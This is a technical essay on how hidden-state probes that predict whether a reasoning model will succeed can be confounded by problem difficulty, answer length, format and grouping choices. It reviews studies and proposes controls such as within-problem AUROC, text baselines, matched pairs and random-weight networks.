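The same problem affects a result in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025). Qwen3-8B made one greedy attempt at each of 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. A probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 overall, 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. David concluded that the model assesses its own success after only a few tokens, and that this signal stays stable "once problem difficulty is controlled."

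The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. If the chances of success, judged from the question, differed by an average of 14 percentage points between two easy problems and 19 points between two hard ones, difficulty alone would give AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.72 by the formula above. Differences of that size are plausible. David's data include only one attempt per problem, so they can't show whether the probe found anything besides difficulty.

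### Bulut's tests

In one of several tests of the difficulty explanation, Bulut measured how well difficulty alone predicts success in a public dataset of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems. The predictor was the leave-one-out pass rate, which is the share of other attempts at the same problem that succeeded, so it never used the text of the attempt being predicted. It reached an AUROC of 0.873, even though it was based on only one other attempt for 92% of problems. On 64 multiple-choice science questions, each attempted 256 times by another model, it reached 0.917.

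Published probes of hidden states have similar AUROCs. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, reports 0.79 for a probe at the first reasoning step and 0.95 overall. The comparison shows that a predictor can reach an AUROC in this range without any information about the attempt. It doesn't show that such probes detect only difficulty, because the pass rate uses the outcomes of other attempts, which a probe doesn't have access to, and the datasets differ.

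The most informative test reconstructed David's experiment. Bulut used public data with 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation at each of 128 MATH problems, and obtained the hidden states by running the finished texts through a compressed copy of the model. After four tokens, a probe like David's had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Bulut then evaluated the same probe on 22 problems with enough successes and failures, using all 5,632 attempts. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. This average weights problems by their number of failures. Weighting them by pairs gave 0.515, also compatible with chance.

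| Tokens generated | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | Within-problem AUROC, probe trained to ignore problem averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 192 | 0.572 | 0.499 | 0.526 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

Bulut tried ten positions between 4 and 512 tokens, and this probe's within-problem AUROC was never distinguishable from chance. A probe trained on all attempts together mostly learns what separates problems, so it could miss a weaker signal that separates attempts. In a later check, shown in the last column, Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training a new probe. The new probe did no better than chance at four tokens but reached 0.556 at 32, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588.

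Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Three problems had clear signals after four tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92, but they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, failed attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as successful ones, because the model sometimes answered almost without reasoning. In the third, lengths were similar, so the texts seem to have diverged early in content. The AUROC of 0.78 is less secure than the other two, because the highest AUROC among the 22 problems reached up to 0.76 when Bulut shuffled the outcomes.

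For David's claim about the first four tokens, this is strong evidence that a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.84 without learning anything about the attempt. It is weaker evidence about later positions, because David's AUROC stayed near 0.8 past 100 tokens, while Bulut's fell to 0.586 after 16. Bulut suggests that information about the problem fades from the most recent hidden states as the text grows. Even if that is right, the reconstruction matches only the start of David's curve and can't explain a pooled AUROC that stays high. The AUROC of the team's refitted direction does stay high, at nearly 0.80 after 200 tokens, so the team needs its own within-problem test.

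Bulut's other main test compared two sets of predictors on new problems. The baseline used the question's difficulty level, topic and text statistics, and which of two models was answering. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the attempt raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval for the change ran from −0.054 to 0.167, which is too wide to exclude a useful improvement. Both models were small and ran in 4-bit form, and all the tests of hidden states used mathematics problems. Bulut doesn't claim that hidden states never contain information about the attempt.

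### Where information about the attempt has appeared

In other studies with repeated attempts, within-problem signals range from none to moderately strong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two open models that had attempted 500 software tasks ten times each. Early in the attempts, the average within-task AUROCs were 0.509 and 0.513. For one model, the sample was large enough to make a value above about 0.55 unlikely. In a collection of attempts by three Llama models, the within-task AUROC of predictors based on the text of the attempts rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, measured on the same set of attempts. Weaker models' failures were easier to predict.

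A probe applied just before the answer can do better. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a probe between the reasoning and the final answer to factual questions. Its within-question AUROCs were 0.650 and 0.637 for two models, though these were 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled values, depending on the dataset. Using the probe to choose among several answers to a question worked about as well as a majority vote. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) had already proposed evaluating confidence within questions for this kind of use.

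Kirin's logic questions are the clearest positive case. The probe was given only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, and it scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. Both answers in a pair were to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain this result. But a classifier given only the words in those tokens reached 75%. The signal was also strongest in pairs where the wrong answer would state its conclusion first, so the probe and the classifier may both have been detecting how soon the model would reach a conclusion. On GSM8K, the probe's accuracy was 53%, with an interval from 45% to 61%.

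*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has perhaps the best chance of finding a strong signal. Reasoning models often reach several provisional answers in one attempt, and the study probed the hidden state at the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained one. A single attempt can contain both right and wrong provisional answers, so a score that depends only on the question can't separate them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes' AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of maths problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC on AIME was above 0.9, although that test had only 104 provisional answers from 25 problems. On MATH, the accuracy of the smaller model's probe rose as the model neared an answer, from about 65% early in a stretch of reasoning to 79% at its end. A signal about the problem that fades with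 distance from the prompt would not produce this rise.

Zhang and colleagues report neither a within-problem AUROC nor a question-based baseline. They also used the probe to stop reasoning early, which cut token use by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy. A difficulty score could produce some of that reduction by stopping early on easy problems. Bulut predicts that the missing controls would substantially shrink the reported signal, and the existing data would probably be enough to test this.

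A signal about the problem can still be useful. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, choosing which tasks to attempt by their estimated chance of success solved 162 tasks within a fixed budget, compared with 53 when taking tasks in turn. Stopping bad attempts after five turns helped only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. So an AUROC of 0.55 could statistically support the team's claim and still be far too low for deciding which attempts to stop early.

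If the team instead claims that its direction predicts which problems the model can solve, it should be careful about calling this the model's sense of its own ability. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted each model's success from its own hidden states and from those of other models that read the same question. On mathematics, the other models' states predicted success equally well. Models agree about 75% of the time on which maths problems they solve, so another model's signs of difficulty could be a proxy for the target model's. The researchers therefore separately analysed questions where the models' outcomes differed. On these, the model's own states predicted success better by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC for factual questions, but still no better for mathematics.

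### Groups that depend on the outcome

When problems have no published difficulty levels, they can be grouped by how often the model failed them. But if the same attempts define the groups and test the direction, the grouping can hide a real signal about the problems. For example, a group might contain all the problems that the model solved in exactly five of ten attempts. Each problem contributes five successes and five failures, so any score that is the same for every attempt at a problem has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in this group, even if it ranks the problems perfectly. If success rates across all problems were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that perfect score would have an AUROC of about 0.66 on new attempts at the problems in this group.

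Leave-one-out pass rates make this worse because they can put a problem's successes and failures in different groups. If "hard" means a pass rate below 0.6, a problem with six successes in ten attempts has all its successes in the hard group (5/9 of the other attempts succeeded) and all its failures in the easy group (6/9 succeeded). Neither group then has both a success and a failure from that problem to compare. It is better to define the groups with half the attempts on each problem and test the direction on the other half.

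A few attempts give only a rough idea of difficulty. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 26% chance of going unsolved in six attempts. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) took maths problems that a model had failed in all six samples and ran the model on them six more times with greedy decoding, altering a hidden state at the end of the prompt in five of those runs. Depending on the model and dataset, 10.3% to 22.9% of these problems were solved in at least one of the new runs. Zhou and colleagues see this as a blind spot of sampling, but the model might also have solved many of these problems in six more ordinary samples. Either way, a group of "unsolved" problems contains some that the model can solve.

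Answer length is another poor basis for groups because it is an outcome of the attempt. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect answers tended to be longer for nearly all the models it tested, even far below the length limit. Selecting attempts by length therefore partly selects them by success, which can create an association that is absent from the full set of attempts (Berkson's paradox).

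Suppose half of 100 attempts are cautious, half fail, and caution has no effect on failure, so each of the four combinations has 25 attempts. If an attempt is long whenever it is cautious or fails, 75 attempts are long. All 25 successes among them are cautious, but only 25 of the 50 failures are. A direction that detects caution therefore predicts success with an AUROC of 0.75 among the long attempts, compared with 0.5 over all attempts. The AUROC is undefined for the short attempts because they all succeed. A team that grouped attempts by length might report that its direction predicts success in long reasoning, even though caution has no effect on success.

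Differences in length can also unintentionally affect which attempts are included. David's sample fell from 1,500 attempts at four tokens to 566 at 512 because the others had already finished, and the remaining problems were harder. The team's reading after 200 tokens likewise excludes every attempt that ends sooner. To compare several reading positions, the team should use only attempts that reach the last position and limit its claim to those attempts.

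Readings taken at a percentage of the attempt have a related flaw, because their position depends on the attempt's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published predictor at 25% of each attempt and got an AUROC of 0.630. At a fixed number of turns, with about as much input, the AUROC was 0.566. Final length alone gave 0.614, so much of the apparent advantage probably came from information about the final length, which isn't available while an attempt is running. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) studies length more safely by ranking the attempts at each question from shortest to longest and comparing accuracy across the ranks, which keeps hard questions from making up most of the longest attempts.

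## Ruling out length, format and topic, and testing on new data

Even attempts at the same problem can differ in length, layout or how often they use phrases like "let me check". If such a difference correlates with failure at every temperature and in every problem group, a direction that tracks it can pass all the checks so far. For claims about differences between problems, topic and format can also explain the result.

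### What the text alone predicts

The simplest control is a classifier that predicts success without hidden states. Researchers train it on the same attempts and data split as the hidden-state classifier, but give it only the output's length, its words or its token probabilities. They should also train a classifier on this information and the hidden states together, because two classifiers with equal AUROCs can still rely on different information.

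Kirin did both on GSM8K. Length features alone gave an AUROC of 0.687, and adding the model's confidence in its tokens raised this to 0.731. Hidden states alone gave 0.745, but length could account for much of that. Combining all the features gave 0.797, a gain of 0.066 over length and confidence (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112).

Kirin later found that length had partly determined the labels. In a rerun on other problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under the original limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could parse were correct. Many "failures" had reached the token limit before finishing. The procedure also cut off each text before the correct number first appeared, so the end of the text depended on the label. A better baseline can't fix these labels, and the team should set its token limit high enough that few attempts reach it.

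When a probe beats a text baseline, the comparison shows only that the information is easier to extract from the hidden states than it is for that baseline to extract from the text. A weak baseline is easy to beat. The comparison doesn't show that the information is missing from the text, because the model computes its hidden states from the text, and a good enough reader could in principle match any probe.

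Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion about a probe. They sampled 144,000 attempts at maths problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best baseline by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information in the hidden states. Their probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Decision trees using eleven text features, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe missed the margin. Logistic regression on the same features reached only 0.755 and 0.738, so the probe would have passed if the researchers had not tried a stronger baseline.

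The hidden states contributed some information beyond the eleven features. Adding the probe's score to those features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, with intervals that excluded zero.

Subhnil and colleagues also asked where a failed attempt goes wrong. They divided each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens, restarted the model from various points and recorded how often it still reached the correct answer. They defined the failing step as the first one after which this success rate never again exceeded 10%. Their baseline for locating it was a *length rule*,

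$$t = \text{round}\bigl(f\,(L-1)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and $f$ is a single fraction fitted to other attempts. The rule works fairly well because failing steps tend to come late, with a median position 70% of the way through for the smaller model.

On 2,289 failed attempts by that model, the length rule came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this task did so 46.3% of the time and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. So the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it can locate failures better than a guess based on length.

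The hidden states may still contain the information. The probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the attempts, roughly equally in each direction, so the probe had not just learned the rule. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one training scheme, though not detectably under another. The labels were also noisy, since they came from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point. For about half of the attempts, the hidden state stored for the last step came from an earlier step.

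How much hidden states help depends on the property being predicted. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline, a gain within the noise. They beat a word-based classifier by 7.4 points at predicting whether a model would refuse or invent an answer. This difference makes sense because correctness, unlike refusal, depends partly on facts outside the model. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), hidden states beat word-based classifiers at identifying reasoning operations in all three models. The exception was breaking a problem into parts, where stock phrases made the words slightly more informative.

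### Regressing a confound out

Another approach is to remove the confound from the hidden states and see whether the probe still works. The team fits a regression that predicts each hidden state $h_i$ from the confounds $c_i$,

$$h_i = a + B\,c_i + r_i,$$

and trains a new probe on the residuals $r_i$. It can also apply the same procedure to the score alone. Subhnil and colleagues did this with five variables, including the length of the attempt and the difficulty and source of the problem. The AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one, so these variables explain part of the probe's success but not all of it.

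Linear regression on length removes only linear relationships with length. If very short and very long attempts both fail, length may have no linear correlation with success, and a direction that encodes distance from the typical length could still predict success after the correction.

The correction can also add a confound to data that didn't contain it, as *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) describes for machine learning in general. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and is unrelated to length, but by chance the fitted slope is 0.001 per token. The correction then changes a value of 0 to −0.2 for an attempt of 200 tokens and to −0.3 for one of 300, so a flexible classifier can recover the length from the corrected feature.

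Removing too much is a more common danger. An attempt's final length depends partly on how the attempt went, so regressing it out can remove some of the signal the team is looking for. The team takes its reading exactly 200 tokens into every attempt, so length so far can't be a confound. The team should control for the words in those 200 tokens instead.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems each from LogiQA (deductive reasoning), ARC-Challenge (inductive reasoning) and αNLI (abductive reasoning, or inferring the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they regressed out the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded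 that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds."

This conclusion doesn't follow, because each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset. The source is therefore the label under another name, and regressing it out subtracts each class's average hidden state. All the classes then have the same average, which leaves a linear probe with nothing to find. To see why, take the case of two classes, with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1 and mean label $\bar y$. For a logistic regression with all weights at zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is

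$$\sum_i (\bar y - y_i)\,r_i = \bar y\sum_i r_i - \sum_{i:\,y_i=1} r_i = 0,$$

since the residuals sum to zero overall and within each class. The loss is convex, so zero weights are the best fit, and the probe gives every example the same prediction. The same argument works for three classes. Sahoo and colleagues used a slightly different regression that shrinks its coefficients, which can leave a small trace.

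A model with three completely separate reasoning systems would therefore have produced the same fall to chance, and so would a model that only recognised the datasets. Neither this experiment nor any other analysis of the same hidden states and labels can distinguish between them.

The other steps don't make up for this. A probe trained to predict the source dataset also reached 100%, but it used the same labels as the original probe. On only LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, which both have four answer options, the probe remained almost perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. It should have been able to reach 66.7%, because αNLI is the only dataset with two options, so something may have gone wrong in that step.

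Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version without it to future work. That version probably wouldn't settle the question either, because the datasets also differ in vocabulary and topic. A better design would include several types of reasoning within one dataset and format, as they suggest, or several datasets for each type. As they rightly warn, 100% accuracy in their current design is not evidence that the model has separate reasoning modes.

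Problem source and outcome are less confounded in the team's data, because school and olympiad problems both produce successes and failures. Regressing out the source therefore leaves differences that a probe can detect.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing examples that are alike except for the property of interest. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, built this into their definition of what a model "encodes". They asked models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, with evidence in the prompt. By their definition, a hidden state encodes the answer if:

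- a linear probe recovers the answer that the evidence supports;
- the same probe gives the opposite answer on a matched prompt where the correct answer is reversed;
- a direction fitted to nonsense prompts and a random direction both stay at chance.

The two prompts in a pair share their topic and almost all their wording, so a probe that detected only the topic would give the same output for both and fail the second condition.

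Ding and Zhang fitted the probe to questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, then tested it without refitting on 80 questions where the evidence contradicted common sense. In each of eight models, the probe recovered the answer the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. This rules out the explanation that the probe tracked common sense, because such a probe would have scored close to zero on these questions.

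Matched pairs control only for what the two prompts share. If one prompt contains "causes" and the other "prevents", a probe that detects the word "prevents" can satisfy the first two conditions. Ding and Zhang therefore ran further tests with matched wording and concluded that surface cues can matter but don't account for the main result.

The team can pair a success with a failure on the same problem at the same temperature, match them on visible features of the first 200 tokens, such as whether they contain "wait", and measure the share of pairs in which the success has the higher score. This needs a lot of data. With one pair from each of 500 problems, the standard error of that share is 0.022, so the test has 80% power only if the true share is about 0.56 or more. Using several pairs per problem would increase the power.

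In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) balanced their labels instead of matching pairs. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word alone could predict the label. The researchers say this design removes shortcuts such as answer length.

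Appending "True" or "False" to each answer doesn't fully rule out length as an explanation for a probe's accuracy. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and 70% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones are correct. A probe could then be right 70% of the time by predicting that the appended word is correct when "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one, and incorrect otherwise. This rule depends on the interaction between length and the appended word, so a weighted sum of the two can't express it, but the small neural networks that Bhandari and colleagues used as their main probes can.

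Trained only on trivia, their probes beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six tests on other question sets. For a small Gemma model, their probe's AUROC on one of these sets was 0.745, compared with 0.654 for the ordinary probe, although the ordinary probe was slightly better on trivia (0.769 against 0.759). The researchers note that the two kinds of probe also use different token positions, so the labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

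### Data where the confound changes

A confound that can't be removed can sometimes be reversed. Suppose a direction detects only whether an attempt is short, and give short attempts a score of 1 and long ones 0. Its AUROC is

$$A = \frac12 + \frac{P(\text{short} \mid \text{success}) - P(\text{short} \mid \text{failure})}{2}.$$

If 80% of successes and 20% of failures are short, a direction that tracks only whether an output is short has an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting success. Its AUROC falls to 0.50 on data where length is unrelated to success, and to 0.20 if the two percentages are swapped. A direction that tracks success independently of length would stay above 0.50 in all three cases.

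*Structured but Silent* (2026) applied this kind of test to probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes were 79.1% accurate, while three classifiers that used only the text reached at most 62.3%. This result is much better evidence against a wording shortcut than high accuracy on ordinary requests would be.

Probes for truth have sometimes failed such tests. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near zero, so they ranked nearly every false statement above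 the true ones.

A direction that detects whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way, because matching pairs make affirmative statements true and negated ones false. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Testing only on new cities would not have revealed this difference between layers.

A test like this needs a strict criterion for success. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, but it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. An AUROC of 0.51 would therefore count as a success even if a probe trained on negated statements would reach 0.99.

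### Testing a frozen direction on whole datasets

Researchers can't anticipate every confound, so the team should also test its direction on datasets that differ in many ways at once:

1. Use the training datasets to fix the layer, reading position, direction, sign, scaling and threshold.
2. Leave out one whole dataset, such as all the olympiad problems, fit the direction on the others, and test it on the one left out. Repeat this for each dataset.
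3. Test the text baseline on the same attempts, along with a probe trained on other problems from the new dataset.
4. Report the AUROC for every dataset, including values below 0.5, and the accuracy at the frozen threshold.

The threshold matters because accuracy can fall on new data even when the AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores for successes and failures are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for successes and 0 for failures. With equal numbers of each, a threshold of 0.5 classifies 69% of attempts correctly. If every score is 1.5 higher on a new dataset, the AUROC is still 0.76, but accuracy at the old threshold falls to 57%.

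Some researchers choose a direction's sign after seeing the test labels, which turns an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65. A direction with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.35 on two datasets would then seem to work on both.

The 2024 blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes trained on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Its author tested each probe on every dataset and measured *recovered accuracy*, the probe's accuracy on a dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%, and the best one averaged 92.8%. The author took this as evidence that the model has a single general notion of truth.

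Recovered accuracy doesn't subtract chance, so it makes transfer look better than it is. On a two-choice dataset where the best probe is 95% accurate, guessing recovers 53% of that accuracy. If the best probe is only 62% accurate, guessing recovers 81% and counts as good transfer. The author told a commenter that these reference accuracies had seemed sensible, but the post doesn't list them. For two datasets, the author also chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy, so the probes weren't completely frozen.

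Later work found that transfer depends on the kinds of truth being compared. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most directions from different tasks had cosine similarities below 0.5, and only well-aligned ones transferred. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred well between five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements, but the same probes did little better than chance at detecting when a model changed its answer to please the user.

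One probe in that study had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It was trained on prompts telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, where true statements counted as lies because they went against the instruction. The low AUROC suggests that the probe had largely learned literal truth, with the sign reversed. Flipping the probe's sign and reporting an AUROC of 0.72 would have hidden this.

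A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. So when a direction fails to transfer, a general direction may still exist, but finding it may require more varied data than the original.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their trivia directions, as predictors of correctness, with a classifier given only an embedding of the question. The embedding is a vector, produced by a separate model, that summarises the question's meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six language models.

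| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Question embedding | Models where the direction did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 6 of 6 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 5 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 6 of 6 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 2 of 6 |

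On most of the datasets other than trivia, the directions held up much better than the embeddings. Testing only on trivia would have made the hidden states seem to add nothing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain a signal about the model's own competence that is not in the question's meaning.

Part of the gap may arise because the directions are differences of means, while the embedding classifier is a logistic regression. In the 2024 tests, linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of means for how features vary together, did better than the plain difference on the dataset it was fitted on but worse on new ones. A mean-difference direction fitted to the embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

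The directions did well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps. The researchers describe this as a failure on mathematical reasoning, which is broader than what the results show. The GSM8K result is the relevant one for a team that wants to predict success in competition mathematics.

### When the relationship reverses

Ishraq and colleagues found a case where a frozen probe's predictions were good on one set of problems and reversed on another. They call a correct answer *robust* if the model still responds correctly after someone rewords the problem or adds a contradictory premise. They had few robustness labels, so they trained linear probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict how long a reference model would reason. They used the predicted length as a measure of difficulty and predicted that answers to easier problems would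 be more robust.

On 34 labelled cases from a competition, the AUROC was 0.883 (95% interval 0.706 to 1.000). On 137 cases from MATH, it was 0.346 (0.246 to 0.447). The MATH interval lies entirely below 0.5, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. Switching the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.654 on MATH but lower it to 0.117 on the competition cases.

The first figure was probably too high, because Ishraq and colleagues decided that easier problems should count as more robust after looking at the same 34 cases. A classifier based on the words in the problem did almost as well on those cases, with an AUROC of 0.871. It was worse than the probes at predicting difficulty on held-out olympiad problems, where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with actual reasoning length, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for the probes. The hidden states therefore helped to predict difficulty,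 but 34 cases were too few to show that they helped to predict robustness.

The probe may have measured difficulty equally well on both sets, and only the relationship between difficulty and robustness may have changed. Ishraq and colleagues trace most of the reversal to one type of rewrite, which they call "domain". This rewrite determined most of the MATH labels, and it was applied to 88% of the easiest MATH problems but only 45% of the hardest, so easy problems had more chances to fail. Among the 39 problems without this rewrite, the easier ones were again more robust.

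They offer this only as a plausible explanation, because they chose the 39 problems after seeing the reversal. The two sets also differ in that the MATH labels come from one model and an older labelling rule, while the competition cases cover four models. Applying the "domain" rewrite to every MATH problem and recomputing the labels would test the explanation directly. If uneven use of the rewrite caused the reversal, most of the reversal should disappear.

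The meaning of the team's label, a correct final answer, can also change, though this seems less likely. On one of Bhandari and colleagues' question sets, about obscure people and things, models often responded with requests for clarification instead of answers, and the automatic grader marked these replies as wrong. A probe could score well there by detecting these requests, or badly by treating them as neither right nor wrong. The team should read a sample of the failures in each dataset before attributing a change in AUROC to its direction.

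## Random baselines and the effect of the analyst's choices

A direction can predict success on new problems and still be weak evidence about what the model has learned. A probe might do nearly as well on a network with random weights, or the researchers might have tried many analyses and reported only the best result. To check for this, researchers run the same method where there is nothing to find, such as on a network with random weights, and vary their analysis choices to see how much the result depends on them.

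### Baselines with nothing to find

The simplest baseline is to shuffle the labels, which works for a probe's score as well as for cosines. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permuted only the labels of its training examples and trained the same classifier again. If $B$ shuffles give scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ and the real labels give $T$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

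If a probe does better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, this shows only that the hidden states and the labels are associated. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to identify prompts that lead to an unusual mode of response. From layer 16 onwards, the probe did better on the real labels than on any of 200 shuffles, so $p$ was 1/201, or about 0.005. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) peaked at 0.87. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never produced such responses. The prompts that led to the unusual mode in the larger model were more ambiguous than the others, and even a small model represents ambiguity.

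In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a baseline for how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these random tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

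On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words.

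Low selectivity can be misleading, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain information about random labels. If a hidden state identifies the word, a probe can learn the word's random tag from it, so high control accuracy may come from the information in the hidden states as well as from a powerful probe.

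A control task also needs items that appear in both the training and test data. The team keeps all attempts at a problem on one side of the split, so if it gave each problem a random label, every probe would have an expected AUROC of 0.5. That would help detect leaks in the split, but it wouldn't measure memorisation.

Because token positions recur, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could use them to adapt control tasks to predicting success. One control gave each position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels only among hidden states at the same position. On multi-step arithmetic, a probe of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.879, which exceeded the controls by 0.132 and 0.180 (its selectivities). The controls thus reached about 0.75 and 0.70, so position may account for a good part of the probe's AUROC. On GSM8K, the probe's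 AUROC was 0.773 and the controls reached only 0.55 and 0.57.

The last baseline is a copy of the model with random weights. Such a network still passes on information about its input, because different words start as different vectors and similar inputs stay fairly similar after multiplication by random matrices. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three models for small sets of hidden-state dimensions that detect given properties. Untrained copies scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.50 is chance.

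Some findings pass this test easily. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained four kinds of probe to recognise true statements about animals. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B's real weights, and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. The gap makes sense if true and false statements use much the same words, since truth then depends on how the words are combined.

| Baseline | What a probe shows by beating it | What this leaves open |
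|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Hidden states and labels are associated | Difficulty, length or wording could explain the association |
| Control task | The probe does better than by memorising recurring inputs | An untrained network might do as well |
| Random weights | Training made the property easier to decode | Another trained model might do as well, and the model may not use the property |

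The team can run its finished attempts through a copy of its model with random weights and train a new probe on the resulting states. This measures how much a probe can learn from the words when the network has learned nothing. A different trained model is a harder baseline to beat, as the 0.72 from the 1-billion-parameter model suggests.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

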